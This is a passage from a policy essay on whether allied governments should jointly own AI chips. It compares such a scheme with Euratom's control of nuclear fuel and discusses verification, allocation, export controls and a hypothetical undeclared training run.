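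The EU and its member states aim to provide over €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's contribution at €5 billion and France's at €100 million. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion has been committed and that the chips will still be American. The difference may include money the EU has yet to budget.

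If private investors pay two-thirds of the cost, they will probably want to own much of the hardware. Governments could still secure computing time by contract, as any large customer can. The gigafactories would then add compute in Europe, but it would not be common property like EuroHPC's largest machines.

The gigafactories might supply computing power to a separate research body. France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch a non-profit early in 2026 to develop advanced models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. The centre, a Brussels think tank that also published the two CERN for AI reports, suggested that the non-profit use the gigafactories' chips. The non-profit would then depend on access to chips it didn't own.

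In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens argue that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN for AI that thousands of scientists have wanted for nearly ten years. Both are directors of a European network of AI laboratories, so they have an interest in public research funding. But their complaint fits the ownership plans, since largely private data centres are quite different from a laboratory that owns its equipment.

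### Pax Silica

The United States has organised its allies to cooperate on the supply of chips rather than to own them jointly. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to work together on the materials and industries behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

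Pax Silica's members want to rely less on China and protect sensitive technology. They can coordinate investment and export policy, but the Pax Silica declaration is not a binding treaty and creates no common body to buy or own chips. A Japanese company still owns its chips, and Japan gets no right to use compute in the United States. This makes Pax Silica easier to join than Belfield's partnership, but members get no guaranteed share of chips or compute.

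### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to shut off both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

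Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting the models or transferring them to foreigners. The department needed no new law or public rule to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. The order treated Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy like any other foreign country, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

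The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access while doing vital research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, accepted that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

By the end of June the department had authorised release to certain trusted partners. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

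Many allied politicians and commentators concluded that their countries had become too dependent on the United States. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes European and Canadian leaders' concern that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports new interest in AI that countries control themselves. The Commission opened the gigafactory bidding less than seven weeks after the order, but the plan predated the order, since the Commission had invited initial expressions of interest in 2025.

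Owning more chips would not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe, because Anthropic controlled the model and the order applied to it wherever it ran. European users could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, or other companies' models. The episode is therefore a better argument for allied countries to develop their own models than to own chips, though they would need many chips to develop models.

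The United States could also restrict exports of the chips themselves, as it already does with China. A European cluster would keep working if American companies stopped selling chips to Europe, but within a few years its chips would be too old to train the most advanced models.

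## Which parts of Euratom's experience apply to AI compute?

Euratom's record suggests that allies who jointly owned AI chips would gain little control over them unless their shared body also had physical possession of them. Euratom owned enriched uranium and plutonium but left both with companies that could use them without limit. A body that ran its own data centres could decide who used the chips, monitor what they were used for and cut the power. EuroHPC already does some of this with supercomputers, but no group of allies has tried it with a leading AI cluster, so any lesson from Euratom is an inference.

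The case for pooling compute depends on what common ownership would add to control over use, fair allocation, bargaining power, inspection, and efforts to keep members from acting alone.

### How chips differ from nuclear fuel

A power station consumes its fuel, so a right to use the fuel had to include a right to use it up. Chips can be used repeatedly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which a computing centre replaced about five a year, or 0.45 per cent. Owners retire chips mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. A common body could therefore lend a chip to one member this week and another the next, and would have no reason to promise either unlimited use.

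Under Article 89 of the Euratom treaty, whoever holds nuclear fuel bears any fall in its value. A chip loses much of its value within a few years, no matter who uses it. If members took turns using the chips, no single holder could bear the loss, so the common body would probably have to recover it by charging for computing time.

Fuel also has to be inside the reactor, whereas people can use chips in another country over a network. Allies could therefore share a cluster without moving it. But an auditor who found all the chips in their proper places would still not know who was using them.

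The Community owned the plutonium that formed in its members' fuel. AI chips produce trained models, which people can copy without moving the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. A common body that owned only the chips might therefore have no claim on the trained models, their most valuable product.

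AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes this objection further, arguing that nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in a few places, while anyone can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. This is a good reason to doubt that controlling chips could stop existing models from spreading. The objection matters less for the next generation of models, because developers still need large numbers of chips to train them.

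### Title and control over use

An owner can normally decide how others use its property. Euratom is a weak precedent for such control because Germany accepted common ownership only in return for the holders' unlimited right of use. A chip treaty need not repeat that bargain, but the common body's control would then come from holding the machines and setting the terms of access. A cloud company has the same control over its customers, even if it leases the chips from someone else.

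Owning the chips would still make some decisions simpler. Under the Euratom treaty, withdrawing material from a company is a penalty for breaking the rules, and an appeal suspends it. A body that lent its own chips for three months at a time could simply decline to renew the loan.

The country that hosts the chips poses a harder problem, because its courts decide whether to recognise the common body's ownership and its police can enter the building. To limit this risk, the body could spread its chips across several countries or keep a way to disable them remotely.

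*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 methods of control are to practical use. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but off-switches built into chips still need research and development. In one design, a chip needs a regularly renewed digital licence and drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expires. The paper cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034, when today's chips would be long out of date.

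Whoever could disable the chips would have power over every government that relied on them. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Several governments could share the power, for example by each holding a cryptographic key needed to start a large training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not decided what should happen if one government does not respond.

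Better security could also weaken the case for ownership. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to avoid foreign-owned compute, partly because a provider could interfere with its customers' work or cut them off. They say this view might change if new hardware made it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. Allies could then rent compute with less fear of tampering, though the provider could still cut them off.

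### Sharing out scarce chips

A sole buyer could stop the richest members from taking everything. Euratom's treaty provided for this by dividing supplies in proportion to orders, but uranium was so plentiful that the Supply Agency let users make their own deals. Advanced chips and memory are scarce in 2026, so a sharing rule would matter from the start.

But a joint buyer can share out only what it can buy. In a shortage, the manufacturer decides which customers to serve first, and a partnership of mid-sized countries would compete with much larger American companies. Unlike the Agency, which had no money to outbid anyone, a chip partnership would need a large purchasing fund and the authority to order years ahead. Even then, it might receive less than its richest member could have bought alone.

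Once it had the chips, the partnership could share them more flexibly than Euratom could have shared uranium. Suppose a member were entitled to a fifth of a cluster of 100,000 chips. It could use 20,000 chips all year, or the whole cluster for about ten weeks:

52 weeks × 20% ≈ 10 weeks

Both options provide the same amount of computing, but a member that wanted to train a large model quickly would prefer the whole cluster. The members would then have to decide who went first. A utility that received its uranium in November instead of March got the same fuel, but a member that trained its AI model nine months later might find that competitors had already overtaken it. A formula based only on quantities would not determine the order, but the partnership could rotate it or auction places in the queue.

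Euratom's equal-access rule would also need to change. Its Supply Agency may not treat users differently because of what they plan to do with the material, provided the use is lawful. A chip partnership would probably want to do so, for instance to put a hospital's service ahead of an experiment or to refuse a training run that its members considered dangerous. It would therefore need agreed priorities, which governments would argue over. Equal access was easier to accept in Euratom because each utility paid for its own fuel. A government that had paid for half of a shared cluster would expect more computing time than one that had paid for a twentieth.

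### One buyer and a dominant supplier

The United States gave Euratom generous terms in 1958, when it wanted a united Western Europe, and again in 1996, when European reprocessing had become important to its trade. A chip partnership would have to buy mostly American chips and might hope for similar treatment, but a company that can sell every chip it makes has little reason to offer a discount, even to a large customer.

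The allies have some bargaining power because the United States also depends on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. A partnership that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have more bargaining power than Euratom had in 1958.

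They could use that position without owning any chips in common, though they would need the political will to confront a country that protects some of them. A single agreement also means that one dispute can cut off every member, as Canada's uranium embargo did in 1977.

A partnership might do better to seek easier export rules than lower prices. Under the 1958 agreement, the United States relied on Euratom's inspectors and let users move American fuel between member states without asking its permission. A similar arrangement could suit the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls on chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location.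 An allied inspectorate could offer to check locations in return for the freedom to move chips between members. Washington would have to trust the inspectors, but the arrangement would not depend on who owned the chips.

### Counting and locating chips

Euratom's inspectors got their right of entry from the safeguards rules, not from common ownership, even though owners can usually inspect their own property.

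Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors have to weigh and sample nuclear material, and their measurements always contain some error. Each advanced chip, by contrast, has its own identity and a cryptographic key that is hard to copy. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It linked only 15 per cent of the chips to particular sites, but it looked only for large sites.

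Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of checking that chips are where they should be:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with their records and test the equipment. | It takes many staff and can be staged. |
| Random return | The owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. | Officials need secure storage and training to spot substitutes. |
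| Response delay | Trusted servers contact a chip and time its reply. | It works only when the chip is running and connected. |

The timing method relies on the speed of light. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, the signal has had time to go at most 1,000 kilometres each way:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can show that a chip is probably in the right region, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its precision as fairly low. Nvidia has also developed software that lets customers report where their chips are. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes building enforcement into the hardware, notes that existing systems of this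 kind only report a location, so someone else has to act on it.

Inspections can fail even when inspectors reach the right building. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels in place of the missing machines, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

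A common body with its own staff in the data centre would be harder to deceive than a visiting inspector. If members kept the chips themselves, the body's legal ownership might help, because it could ask for a randomly chosen chip back as its own property. But a seller could also require members to hand over chips on request through a contract, and an export authority could do so through a licence.

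### Seeing what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing.

Research published since then suggests that they could at least identify the general type of computing. Training a model repeats a cycle of calculation and communication, which affects how much electricity the chips draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and could distinguish training from running a finished model and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting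 AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter serving a whole data centre. The simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and hiding them was possible but expensive.

These results are promising, but one comes from a single chip and the other from a simulation. Neither method can show whether a training run is for medicine or cyberattacks. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate checks on a chip's use as less effective than the best checks on its location.

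Inspectors could combine power measurements with other evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns nothing about what the chips are computing. That would matter to companies that feared for their secrets, as German industry did in 1956.

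Possessing the chips would make these methods easier to use. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge the readings that its own chips report, so inspectors need their own sensors and physical access. A common body could install the sensors when it built the data centre. If the body owned the chips but kept them in a member's building, it would also need inspection rights, as Euratom did.

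If no method gave enough assurance, the overseers could insist that the chips stay off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for this, with inspectors checking that the chips remain off. Allies who had paid billions for a cluster would probably accept that only in an emergency.

### Members that go alone

Pooling might discourage a member from starting its own project, though Euratom did not discourage France, which had its own uranium and built its own military plants. An ally would find it much harder to make advanced chips alone. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

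The treaty automatically made Euratom the owner of all civil enriched uranium and plutonium, at a time when private companies owned almost none of it. Allies that copied this rule would be claiming ownership of chips on which companies had already spent many billions. They could follow Euratom's example and let the companies keep using the chips and profiting from them, but ownership would then give the allies little extra control. If the allies pooled only the chips they bought together, each member could keep buying others for a national cluster alongside the shared one.

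An agreement by chipmakers to supply only the partnership would be a stronger constraint. But the suppliers and their governments would enforce it, and it would work just as well if members owned their chips separately.

Technical progress may loosen such constraints. AI Frontiers argues that better methods can improve models without more powerful chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on machines spread across continents. Those models are small by current standards, and a country trying to match the leaders would still need a large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites with the power of 10,000 H100 chips or more if nobody was hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The partners would therefore be more likely to discover a cluster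 that an ally had built to rival the shared one than a small secret laboratory.

### An illustration: the undeclared training run

Suppose three allies, A, B and C, jointly own 100,000 H100 chips, with 50,000 in A, 30,000 in B and 20,000 in C. Ally A tells their common body that it is using 40,000 of the chips to run public services, but starts training a powerful model on them.

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory. If A achieved 40 per cent of that, its training run would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day:

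40,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

It would reach 10²⁵ operations after about seven days and 10²⁶ after about 72. Ansari explains that EU law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above the first level, and Belfield describes the second as a common threshold for closer scrutiny.

The common body's options depend on the terms of the agreement:

| Stage | Euratom-style terms | Possession, allocation and shut-off |
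|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A holds the chips and has an unlimited right to use them. | A asks the body for computing time for a stated purpose. |
| Detection | Inspectors check A's records and visit the site. | The body's staff monitor power, data traffic and the jobs on each chip. |
| A refuses entry | A court rules on access within three days, or the body issues an emergency order. | The body's staff are already inside. |
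| Stopping the run | The body sets A a deadline and can then go to court. | The body suspends A's account or cuts the power. |
| The chips afterwards | A normally keeps them. | The body can give the computing time to B and C. |
| The model | A keeps it. | The body controls the copy on its machines, but A may have another. |

Under Euratom-style terms, A would break the rules by making a false declaration, not by training the model in itself, since Article 77 in the European Union's consolidated text requires the Commission to make sure that users do not divert material from its declared use. If the body became suspicious on day two and A refused to admit its inspectors on day three, a court order might arrive on day six, and A's own authorities would have to enforce it. The run would probably have passed 10²⁵ operations by the time the inspectors had collected their evidence.

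If a company ran the data centre for A, the body could order the company to surrender the chips. An appeal would suspend the order unless the court required immediate enforcement. A ten-week case would give A almost enough time to reach 10²⁶ operations, even though the body would still legally own every chip.

If the body possessed the chips and could shut them off, it could stop the run within hours of confirming its suspicions. A could appeal afterwards, but its model would not improve in the meantime. The body would still need to be careful, because other work can look like training on a power meter and A might be running real public services on the same chips. It could first freeze only the suspicious job and save its data, then ask A for an explanation.

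The voting rule could undo these advantages. If all three allies had to agree to suspend a job, A could block the suspension of its own run. If two were enough, B and C could deprive A of chips it had helped pay for, and A might refuse to join on those terms. The allies could let the body's director suspend a job for a few days and require a vote to extend the suspension.

A could also send police to take over the data centre on its territory. It would gain at most the 50,000 chips there, but that is more than the run needs. The body could cut A off from the other 50,000 chips and the common software, and perhaps persuade the manufacturer to stop supplying A. Unless the chips had working off-switches, the body could not reliably stop the machines A had seized.

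### Chips for military use

A could avoid much of this dispute by declaring that its training run was for defence. Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, safeguards and Community ownership both end when military processing begins. The same rule for chips would let A remove 40,000 of them from the common body's control just when the others wanted to inspect them.

An exemption based on purpose would also be harder to apply to chips than to uranium. Military processing may change uranium physically or move it to a different plant. A chip needs neither change, and could serve a hospital and an air force on the same day, perhaps running the same model for both. The exemption would therefore depend mainly on what each government said its chips were used for.

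A complete ban on military work would be clearer, but governments would probably not give up such a useful technology, and some might refuse to join. The allies could instead keep military computing out of the common cluster and let each government buy separate chips for defence. The allies would then know which machines they could inspect, but little about the others.

If members insisted on using common chips for defence, the agreement could require them to give notice, pay for the chips and move them to a separate site, and could limit how many they withdrew each year. Britain gave notice of its withdrawals from Euratom's safeguards and later chose to limit them. A limit on chips would have to be written into the agreement rather than voluntary, because a government that could withdraw half the cluster at will would have little reason to fear the common body's power to shut chips off.

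Even a strict limit on withdrawals would not cover trained models. A government could openly train a model on the common cluster for civil purposes, then copy it to a military computer. The allies could forbid this in the model's licence, as the United States forbade military use of plutonium made with its fuel. But inspectors would have no right to enter the exempt military site to check.
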